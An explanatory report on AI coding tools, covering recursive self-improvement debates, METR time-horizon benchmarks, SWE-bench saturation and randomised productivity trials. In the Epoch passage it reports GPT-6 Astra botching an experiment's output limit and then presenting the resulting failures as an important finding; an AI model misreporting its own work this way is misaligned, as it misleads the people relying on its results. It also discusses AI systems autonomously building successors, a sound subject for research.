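# Have AI Coding Tools Changed the Economics of Software, and Do They Speed Up AI Itself?

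## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to test it

AI coding tools are programs that use large language models to write, edit and test computer code. They began in 2022 by completing a programmer's next line, and some can now take a task described in plain English and work on it alone for hours. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an overview of the debate, OpenAI's president gave a similar share for OpenAI's code in April.

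Both companies use such code to build their next models, so people tend to run two claims together: that AI has changed the economics of software, and that AI is now speeding up AI. The two need different evidence, and both lean on a plainer claim about the individual programmer. That makes three questions:

- **Productivity.** Does a programmer with these tools get more useful work done?
- **The industry.** Have the costs, output, jobs and structure of the software business changed as a result?
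- **The loop.** Does AI that helps to build AI speed up its own improvement, and strongly enough for the speeding-up to feed on itself?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Programmers could work twice as fast while their employers' costs hardly change, because the delays are outside programming. The industry could also change a great deal without the loop. Favaro and Clark expect major changes even if models never improve beyond their present level. And the loop could run inside AI companies without much effect outside them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by separating "narrow" abilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which raise output in the wider economy.

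"More productive" can mean two things. The speed gain is how much faster a given task goes with AI. The value gain is how much more useful work a person produces, after accounting for changes in which tasks they choose to do. The two differ because people take on less valuable tasks when those tasks require less effort. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude to build exploratory tools and do long-deferred cleanup that would not have happened otherwise. If a programmer finishes such a cleanup in an afternoon instead of a month, the speed gain on that task is very large. The value gain is what the cleanup was worth, which was presumably less than a month of the programmer's time, since nobody had already done it.

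### From autocomplete to asynchronous agents

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts coding tools by how much they do before a person has to step in. The dates below come from the paper. Its measurements exclude chatbots because people use them for so much besides code.

| Generation | From | What the tool does | What the programmer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | June 2022 (GitHub Copilot) | Suggests the next lines during typing | Accepts or rejects each suggestion and writes the rest |
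| Chatbots | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | Explain code, look for errors, draft short pieces | Copies the result into the editor and tests it |
| Synchronous agents | Early 2025 | Edit several files, run the code, revise it | Watches, redirects and approves |
| Asynchronous agents | May 2025 | Take a task and return a finished proposal | Sets the task and reviews the result |

Coding tools moved to agents soon after the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The distinction between the two kinds of agent has since blurred. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both be used either way, and a programmer may supervise one job closely and hand over the next. The date of a study matters as much as its design, because measurements from 2023 are of autocomplete or chatbots, and there is no good reason to expect the same results from agents.

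### One change, from code to release

Suppose the export button in a company's application stops working. Someone reports the fault in an issue tracker, a shared list of things to fix, and a programmer takes the job. The programmer opens a branch, a separate version of the code where edits don't affect anyone else's work, finds the cause, and changes perhaps forty lines across three files. The programmer then saves the changes with a description as a commit, which the team can later undo. A larger job would need several commits. Once the button works, the programmer submits a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the change before it joins the main code. A colleague reads it, perhaps asks for a correction, and merges it.

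At this point, customers still have a broken button. They get the repair only after the team packages the main code as a release, which is a numbered version with a list of changes, and the customers install it.

Autocomplete speeds up the typing of those forty lines but doesn't help with the later steps. A synchronous agent can find the cause, edit the files and run the tests while the programmer watches, and can help describe the commit. An asynchronous agent receives the issue much as a colleague would, works on a machine in the cloud and returns a draft pull request. The programmer Simon Willison now treats the pull request as the unit of work. Claude Code or Codex opens it, and he uses it to bundle commits until a feature is complete. In the scheme that Demirer and colleagues use, people still handle the release.

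Suppose the repair takes ten hours, four of them spent writing code. Even if a tool reduced the writing time to zero, the other six hours would remain, so the repair would reach customers at most about 1.7 times as fast. The parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into this limit when more code moved through the company and human review became a new bottleneck.

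Demirer and colleagues build their model of software production on the same logic. In the model, as long as a tool's output needs human review, unreviewed output adds nothing, and a gain made early in the chain shrinks at each step towards release. A modest improvement near the end of the chain can therefore be worth more than a much larger one at the start. Lines of code, commits, pull requests and releases are also not interchangeable measures of output, because lines of code can multiply while releases barely rise.

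### What a changed software economy would look like

AI coding tools have changed the economics of software only if they save someone money. The most direct sign would be a lower cost per working feature, including salaries, review, later repairs and the AI itself. Favaro and Clark write that producing code and running experiments now take almost no human time, but that the computing still has to be paid for. A company can therefore spend less on salaries and still save nothing overall, if the difference goes to computing.

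Because more software would matter little unless people used it, Demirer and colleagues count new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, separately from those applications' ratings or downloads. If the number of applications grows but use does not, the extra ones may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The marketplace data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for a good part of the benefit.

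Cheaper development should also let in new firms, since a small team could attempt what once took a large one. Their entry matters if they win customers from established companies or force them to cut prices. Prices have to be read alongside margins, because unchanged prices alone prove very little. Buyers get the saving as lower prices when competition is strong, but when it is weak the software firm keeps the saving as a wider margin, unless the AI company behind the tool can charge enough to take it.

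Hiring is probably the hardest sign to interpret, because cheaper programming can increase or reduce it. The direction depends on an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1 per cent. If a café cuts its prices by 1 per cent and sells 2 per cent more coffee, the price elasticity of its sales is 2 (economists would add a minus sign, since price and sales move in opposite directions). If it sells only half a per cent more, the elasticity is one half.

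Suppose programmers become 1 per cent more productive and the whole saving reaches customers as lower prices. With an elasticity of 2, customers buy 2 per cent more software and firms need about 1 per cent more programmers, whereas with an elasticity of one half, firms need about half a per cent fewer. AI could therefore transform the industry without reducing employment, and employment could fall for other reasons, such as higher interest rates. The mix of people hired, such as the share of juniors, may also shift even if the total does not change.

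### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, extended the argument and popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in works published in 2001 and 2008.

The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) now covers claims of very different strength. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, sort them in a note for METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models. They write that everyone who uses the term has in mind some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, require nothing more. By that standard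 RSI is already happening, but it has been happening for a very long time, because almost any technology in history has contributed to its own improvement, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. The note also puts the forum LessWrong in this group, although LessWrong's own wording is a little stricter, since it requires a system to improve its ability to improve itself and not just to get better.

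Favaro and Clark define RSI far more strictly, reserving the term for "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and they state that nobody has reached it. A month before their essay, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term more loosely, to Anthropic's report that AI was helping to speed up AI research, and OpenAI has written of "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, has used both senses. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes his distinction between a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether RSI has begun because they define it differently.

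In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert sets out three conditions for recursive self-improvement (RSI): models build further models in a closed loop, each round brings a bigger improvement than the last, and friction does not slow the process down. The METR note classes this as growth faster than exponential. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. Growth is faster than exponential when that rate keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Growth can be faster than exponential without doing this, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a class of such paths. Lambert expects neither faster-than-exponential growth nor an explosion, because the loop is real but "lossy", and thinks progress will look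 closer to a straight line in hindsight.

Cunningham and colleagues drop RSI as a technical term and instead test for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. That condition matters because the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, by an estimate they cite, and models would have improved quickly from that alone. Researchers can isolate what the loop itself contributes only by holding such inputs fixed, at least on paper.

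This test is also separate from autonomy. A laboratory can pass it with human researchers, provided their number does not grow, and a laboratory with no humans would fail it if each discovery made the next one hard enough to find. Clark told Axios in May 2026 that there was a better than 60 per cent chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. That forecast is about autonomy and does not cover how quickly AI would improve.

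### Why a loop can exist and still fade

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Better models help researchers raise efficiency, and higher efficiency yields better models, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose that each 1 per cent rise in efficiency lets a laboratory add to efficiency half a per cent faster, an elasticity of one half. By the time efficiency has quadrupled, the additions come twice as fast as at the start. But the base is four times as large, so the percentage growth rate has halved, even though AI is contributing more to its own improvement than at the start.

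If the elasticity is 1.5, a base four times as large brings additions eight times as fast, so the growth rate doubles. The growth rate rises with the base only when the elasticity is above one.

Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that a process feeding back on itself "should either flatline or blow up", with only a very narrow gap between. One reader objected that effort within a single field brings diminishing returns, so steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. The gap is narrow if outside inputs stay fixed, because steady growth then requires an elasticity of exactly one. But companies keep adding inputs, so a weak loop with a growing budget can look much like a strong one from outside. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that puts the equivalent elasticity well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors,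 where steady progress has required ever more research effort.

The elasticity can also change over time. Some gains have a ceiling. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already reaches half of the chip's possible efficiency, that efficiency can only double. Other gains stall because they depend on something AI has not made cheaper, such as data, computing power for experiments, or human judgement. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of model-building than at others, which would produce "growth spurts" in which progress accelerates until the parts that have not improved hold it back. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly points out that if 95 per cent of a process is automated and the remaining 5 per cent still takes as long as before, the whole process can run at most twenty times as fast. Interconnects argues that plenty of researchers can direct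 three or four agents, but very few could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day.

According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth cannot head for infinity unless the time it takes to go round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero.

The bottleneck that critics raise most often is human judgement. Favaro and Clark respond that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well, and that "research taste" may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire. Cunningham and Whitfill make a weaker claim in the METR note. They list shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might not last, but they don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

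## Tests of what coding models can do, from o1 onwards

Models have changed faster than researchers can study the people who use them. Tests of a model working alone keep up better because a computer can do most of the grading and a full set of runs takes weeks at most. These tests show what a model can do with a clearly stated problem, which puts a rough limit on what it could do for a programmer. The trend in the results also helps show whether AI is speeding up its own development, since if it is, the results should eventually improve faster.

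### How o1 differed from earlier models

Earlier language models learned mostly by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, and they started answering questions immediately. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which first writes a long chain of reasoning that users don't see. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times, each attempt gets a score, and the training strengthens whatever led to good scores. OpenAI reports that o1 learned through this training to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when the first one failed.

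OpenAI gave few details of the method. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside reconstruction, concludes that o1 has no separate search program and that the model learned to search for solutions within its own reasoning. Outsiders generally assume that the training relied on problems with checkable answers, because reinforcement learning needs reliable scores for an enormous number of attempts. Code suits this well because a computer can test a program in seconds, with no person to judge the result, and much existing software already comes with tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) contrasts checkable tasks with work such as choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

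o1's other novelty was that it did better when it used more computing power on an answer. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12 per cent of the problems. o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each problem, 83 per cent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 per cent when a scoring program chose among 1,000. These gains required no further training of o1, but they raised the cost of answering each question.

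OpenAI tested its models in programming contests. In simulated rounds of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same conditions as the human contestants. It scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. So the model could often produce a winning program but could not reliably select it from its other attempts. Its successor, o3, reached gold within the 50-submission limit.

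There is very little direct evidence on whether o1 made programmers more productive. The closest in OpenAI's announcement is a test in which human trainers compared unlabelled answers from o1-preview, the early version, and GPT-4o, and preferred o1-preview's by a large margin on coding. The trainers judged single answers, not finished software. Synchronous agents arrived only a few months later, and METR's trials with working programmers began with the tools of early 2025. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview and marked o1 for retirement. The lasting contribution of o1 is probably its training method, which later coding agents depend on.

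### SWE-bench and its saturation

A contest problem is short and starts from an empty file, whereas most paid programming changes software that already exists. SWE-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), uses real faults that people have already repaired in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the model receives the code as it stood before the repair, along with the report of the fault, and writes a set of edits. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the repair works. Others pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which catches a repair that breaks something else. For the broken export button, one test might press the button and look for a file, while the rest check that saving and printing still work.

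In mid-2025 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had screened for fair tasks, was about 75 per cent, according to a comment in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), by tdo. By 2026 AI Productivity, a site about AI tools, described the top scores as near-perfect. Epoch estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks are flawed, so a score in the nineties leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. Some of the flaws can lower a model's score unfairly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers wrote the tests to check one particular repair, so they can reject a different repair that is just as good.

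Harder tests separated the models again for a while. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3 per cent on the more difficult SWE-Bench Pro, against 58.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. Epoch gets round saturation by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores on the index's software-engineering version of 167 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 164 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Such a scale can rank models long after any single test has stopped distinguishing between them, but a three-point difference can't be converted into hours or money.

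### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. An outside review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, says they had up to eight hours and earned extra for speed or success. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.

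Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR checks suspicious runs for cheating. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If h is the model's horizon and t is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success, p, is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls away on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With b = 1, the model would succeed four times in five on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its horizon at 80 per cent reliability was only 25 minutes.

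The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long people take, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. Among tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who, like a recent hire, were new to the project. Someone who already knew the code would often need less time, so a two-hour horizon often covers less than two hours of that person's work.

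*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2 managed two-second tasks. Growth since then has been faster than even METR's own staff expected. Before Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with 40 hours towards the top of the likely range. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Cotra withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

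By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to the new figures, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes from The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

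| Model | METR published | Time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | About 50 minutes | Outside review |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes | METR's paper |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | METR |
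| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | Faisal |

The long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR also changed its task set twice over this period and corrected an error in its curve-fitting in March 2026, so small differences between rows mean little.

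### Why the doubling time shortened

If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold in a year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that the doubling time may have shortened to four months during 2024, which would mean eightfold growth in a year. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 a year apart, and the horizon rose from 50 minutes for the first to twelve hours for the second. With a seven-month doubling time, it would have risen to just under three hours.

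Some of the acceleration could come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A small gain in ability therefore raises a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much larger gain. The leading models passed through much of the easier range before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, just when the trend first seemed to steepen. This can't explain the later growth, because difficulty rises steadily with task length above 30 minutes and the horizon has kept growing at the faster rate.

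Errors in the human times affect METR's time horizons more than the rate at which they double. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but this possible bias remains untested.

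The acceleration is probably real, but its timing makes it hard to attribute to AI speeding up AI research. The trend steepened in 2024, when programmers still had only autocomplete and chatbots, and it is hard to see how those tools could have doubled the pace of progress. Agents have since become far more capable, yet the doubling time has only fallen from about four months to 3.6, a change small enough to be noise.

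More computing power alone doesn't explain the faster doubling either, because the computing used in training was already growing four- to fivefold a year when the horizon doubled every seven months. The obvious candidate is a change in how companies used that power. In 2024 they began to put much more of it into reinforcement learning and into longer reasoning at answer time. METR's original paper attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. OpenAI says reinforcement learning taught o1 many of the same abilities.

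*METR time horizons now 10x/year* makes this argument and also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Suppose a company has a training budget of 100, of which 1 goes to reinforcement learning. It can raise that 1 to 10 for a total of 109, and then to 100 for a total of 199. The next tenfold increase would take the total to 1,099. The company can afford the first two increases within a year or two, but after that its spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as its whole budget.

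The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but the prediction has another year to run. If the horizon keeps doubling every three or four months even though reinforcement learning already takes a large share of computing, the training explanation will look weaker, and it will look more likely that AI-assisted research is contributing. Comparing different kinds of work could also help separate the two explanations. A general speed-up of AI research should improve models at most things, while a gain from reinforcement learning should be largest where a computer can check the answer. METR's results fit the second pattern better, but they don't rule out AI speeding up its own development, because it could be helping researchers with reinforcement learning in particular.

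On present evidence, the shorter doubling time is weak evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI development. The new training method explains when the change began and where the gains are largest. AI's contribution may have grown since, but a chart of model abilities can't separate it from everything else that AI companies have increased. Evidence of that contribution has to come from inside the companies, as in METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

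### Passing a test and doing the job

An automatic test checks only what its writer thought to check. To see how much such tests miss, METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI agents' changes for SWE-bench tasks as they would real pull requests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. The study was fairly small, with four maintainers, three projects and 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

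Maintainers can be inconsistent or too strict, so METR also had them review human-written changes and used the results to adjust the AI's score, and the finding of one half includes that adjustment. According to daily.dev's summary of the study, the maintainers objected to poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and sometimes changes that didn't do what they were supposed to. The summary also mentions weaker evidence that maintainers' ratings have improved more slowly than benchmark scores, which would mean the benchmark overstates how fast the models are improving as well as how capable they are.

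METR's study shows that code that passes its tests can still leave a reviewer a good deal of work. This matters for productivity because a programmer who has to find and fix the faults loses part of the time saved. METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of work that maintainers would accept. A human contributor would get comments and try again, but the agents had no such chance. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the study does not cover Claude Opus 4.6 or later models.

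In its November update, METR looked for the same gap in research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, as Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models of the same generation can finish a week-long programming task. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI benchmarks, was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended work and welcomed the broader tests.

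Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which is closer to an ordinary job. The first round, in October 2026, used six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch scored the results against the standard it sets for its employees, and 100 per cent would mean it could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

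That does not mean the models did 65 per cent of the work, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that take most of a person's time. For example, they could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reader would have had to understand the experiment to spot the mistake. Hong and colleagues write that if an employee had submitted any of these pieces of work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

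A second round followed within a month, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard. The six included the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so even the top score on that index did not mean that a model could do Epoch's work to the standard Epoch requires.

Epoch is one small employer, and much of its work is research and writing, so these scores are only indirect evidence about programming. The models did better on its coding and data analysis tasks than on open-ended ones. They can also be useful without meeting the standard on every task. Epoch dropped the task of making basic charts from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.

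## Randomised trials with working programmers

Tests of a model working alone leave out the programmer, who has to decide what to ask for, read the result and fix it. To learn whether AI helps programmers get more done, researchers need to compare work done with and without it. Comparing users with non-users is easy but unreliable, because users may be keener or more skilled, or may be working on new projects where work goes faster. Any of these differences would make AI look useful even if it had no effect.

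Random assignment deals with this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the tool, the two groups differ in skill, enthusiasm and type of project only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how big a difference luck alone would produce. Researchers usually report a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If that range includes zero, the trial has not ruled out zero effect.

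Researchers can randomise by person or by task. If they randomise by task, every programmer works both with and without AI tools, so the very large differences between programmers mostly cancel out. Researchers also have to decide what to measure. Time spent on a set task is easy to interpret, but the task may not resemble programmers' usual work. Pull request counts cover ordinary work, but they can rise simply because people split the same work into smaller pieces. The field has not settled on a measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 different measures across the studies it reviewed, with a study typically using five.

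### The Copilot trials of 2022 and 2023

The best-known result in this field comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), which tested GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, in May and June 2022. Most of the team worked at Microsoft or GitHub, which sells Copilot. They hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave 45 of them Copilot. Each programmer was timed until the program passed twelve tests, which the programmers could see, and was paid between $20 and $160 depending on speed. The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the other group 161, a reduction of 55.8 per cent (confidence interval 21 to 89 per cent).

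The effect is probably real, but it applies to a narrow kind of work. The task was short, started almost from scratch and resembled a lot of code that the model had probably seen in training. The averages also leave out the 10 people with Copilot and the 15 without it who failed to finish. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the literature, describes this result as the most repeated productivity figure in its collection and reports that every later extension to a broader population produced a smaller one.

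*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes similar trials that two companies ran on their own staff. At ANZ Bank, about 100 programmers solved algorithmic problems in Python 42 per cent faster with Copilot. At Google, 96 programmers did a more realistic task 21 per cent faster with AI, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for skill and familiarity with the task.

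*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary work rather than set tasks. It analysed trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had run while deciding whether to adopt Copilot. The trials included 4,867 programmers in total. Each company gave a random part of its staff access before the rest, and the main measure was how many pull requests each programmer completed per week.

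Many of those with access never used it. At Microsoft, only 8.5 per cent of the chosen group signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5 per cent only after two reminders months later. Cui and colleagues therefore scaled up the effect of the offer to estimate the effect on users. If an offer raises a group's output by 4 per cent and 40 per cent of the group accept it, the effect on those who accept is 10 per cent, provided the offer doesn't affect the others. Scaling also multiplies the noise, so the estimates are very imprecise even with thousands of people. The intervals below follow from the standard errors Cui and colleagues report.

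| Company | Trial ran | Change in weekly pull requests among users | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | September to October 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three combined | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

Another trial at Accenture was abandoned after the company laid off 42 per cent of the participants. Its results suggest that programmers made fewer pull requests with Copilot, but they are very uncertain. Including them lowers the combined estimate to 21 per cent. The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a slightly higher share of pull requests from Copilot users, while at Accenture the users' code more often failed to compile. Less experienced programmers at Microsoft were more likely to adopt Copilot and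 gained more from it. Peng and colleagues had seen the same tendency among their freelancers, but at Google senior staff gained more.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 productivity studies published up to 2025, ten of them randomised. It measured each effect in standard deviations so that times and counts could be compared. The average gain was 0.73 in laboratory studies, enough to put a typical AI user ahead of about three quarters of the people working without it. It was 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither differs reliably from zero. The exact figures are imprecise because there were only three company studies and four open-source ones, but the drop from laboratory to workplace is statistically significant. The pooled gain did not grow as newer studies were added,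 although the models had improved a great deal.

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR designed its trial to avoid both weaknesses, the artificial task and the elastic count (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average and had each made about 1,500 commits to them. The projects were mature, averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

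Each programmer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as repairs and new features, and broke up any that would take more than about two hours. They then forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. METR next used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the programmer could use AI on that job. Because the jobs were listed before the toss, programmers could not appear more productive with AI by splitting their work into more pieces. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All the programmers recorded their screens and reported the hours they spent, including any on corrections after review. They were paid $150 an hour.

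Between February and June 2025 they completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. A plain comparison of averages has the AI tasks taking 34 per cent longer, but by chance those tasks were also somewhat harder, judging by the forecasts. METR corrected for this with a regression of the form

log T = a + b·A + c·log F + noise

where T is the time a task took, F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, and A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not. The effect of AI is exp(b) − 1. It came out at 0.19, so tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

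This result was unexpected. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Economists predicted a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning experts 38 per cent, and METR paid both groups for accuracy. After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent.

### Why the tools slowed people down

Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the model's output and doing nothing visible. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other nine. With 16 programmers, none of these comparisons is strong evidence on its own.

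Several of the five likely causes relate to how well the programmers knew their projects. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done often, and less on unfamiliar ones. One programmer, who was using a feature of the version-control system for the first time, estimated that AI had saved three hours. In code the programmers knew well, the model was more like a new contributor, because it lacked undocumented knowledge such as which odd-looking line was there to support an old format. The size of the projects made this worse, and programmers complained that AI edited code unrelated to the task.

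The models were also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions, so they often read and tested code, and sometimes rewrote it, before throwing it away. More than half said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted. They spent about 9 per cent of their time on the AI tasks reviewing and cleaning up the model's output, and about 4 per cent waiting for it.

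AI was optional, so programmers could have stopped using it if they had noticed that it was slowing them down. Becker and colleagues think the programmers did not notice, and list this as the last of five likely causes of the slowdown.

One participant, the sole active maintainer of a browser engine of about a million lines, did 19 tasks, nine of them with AI, over a month of weekends. When asked to write tests, the agent kept ignoring conventions that were plain from the neighbouring files, so the maintainer had to check everything and keep refining the instructions. After enough refining, the agent would produce three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong in some bizarre way and need a restart. One batch of tests that should have taken an hour took 4 hours 20 minutes. This overrun alone is weak evidence that AI slowed the work, since the maintainer also misjudged how long some tasks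 without AI would take. The maintainer later thought that getting the agent to do repetitive work had been more fun than typing it out, but not faster.

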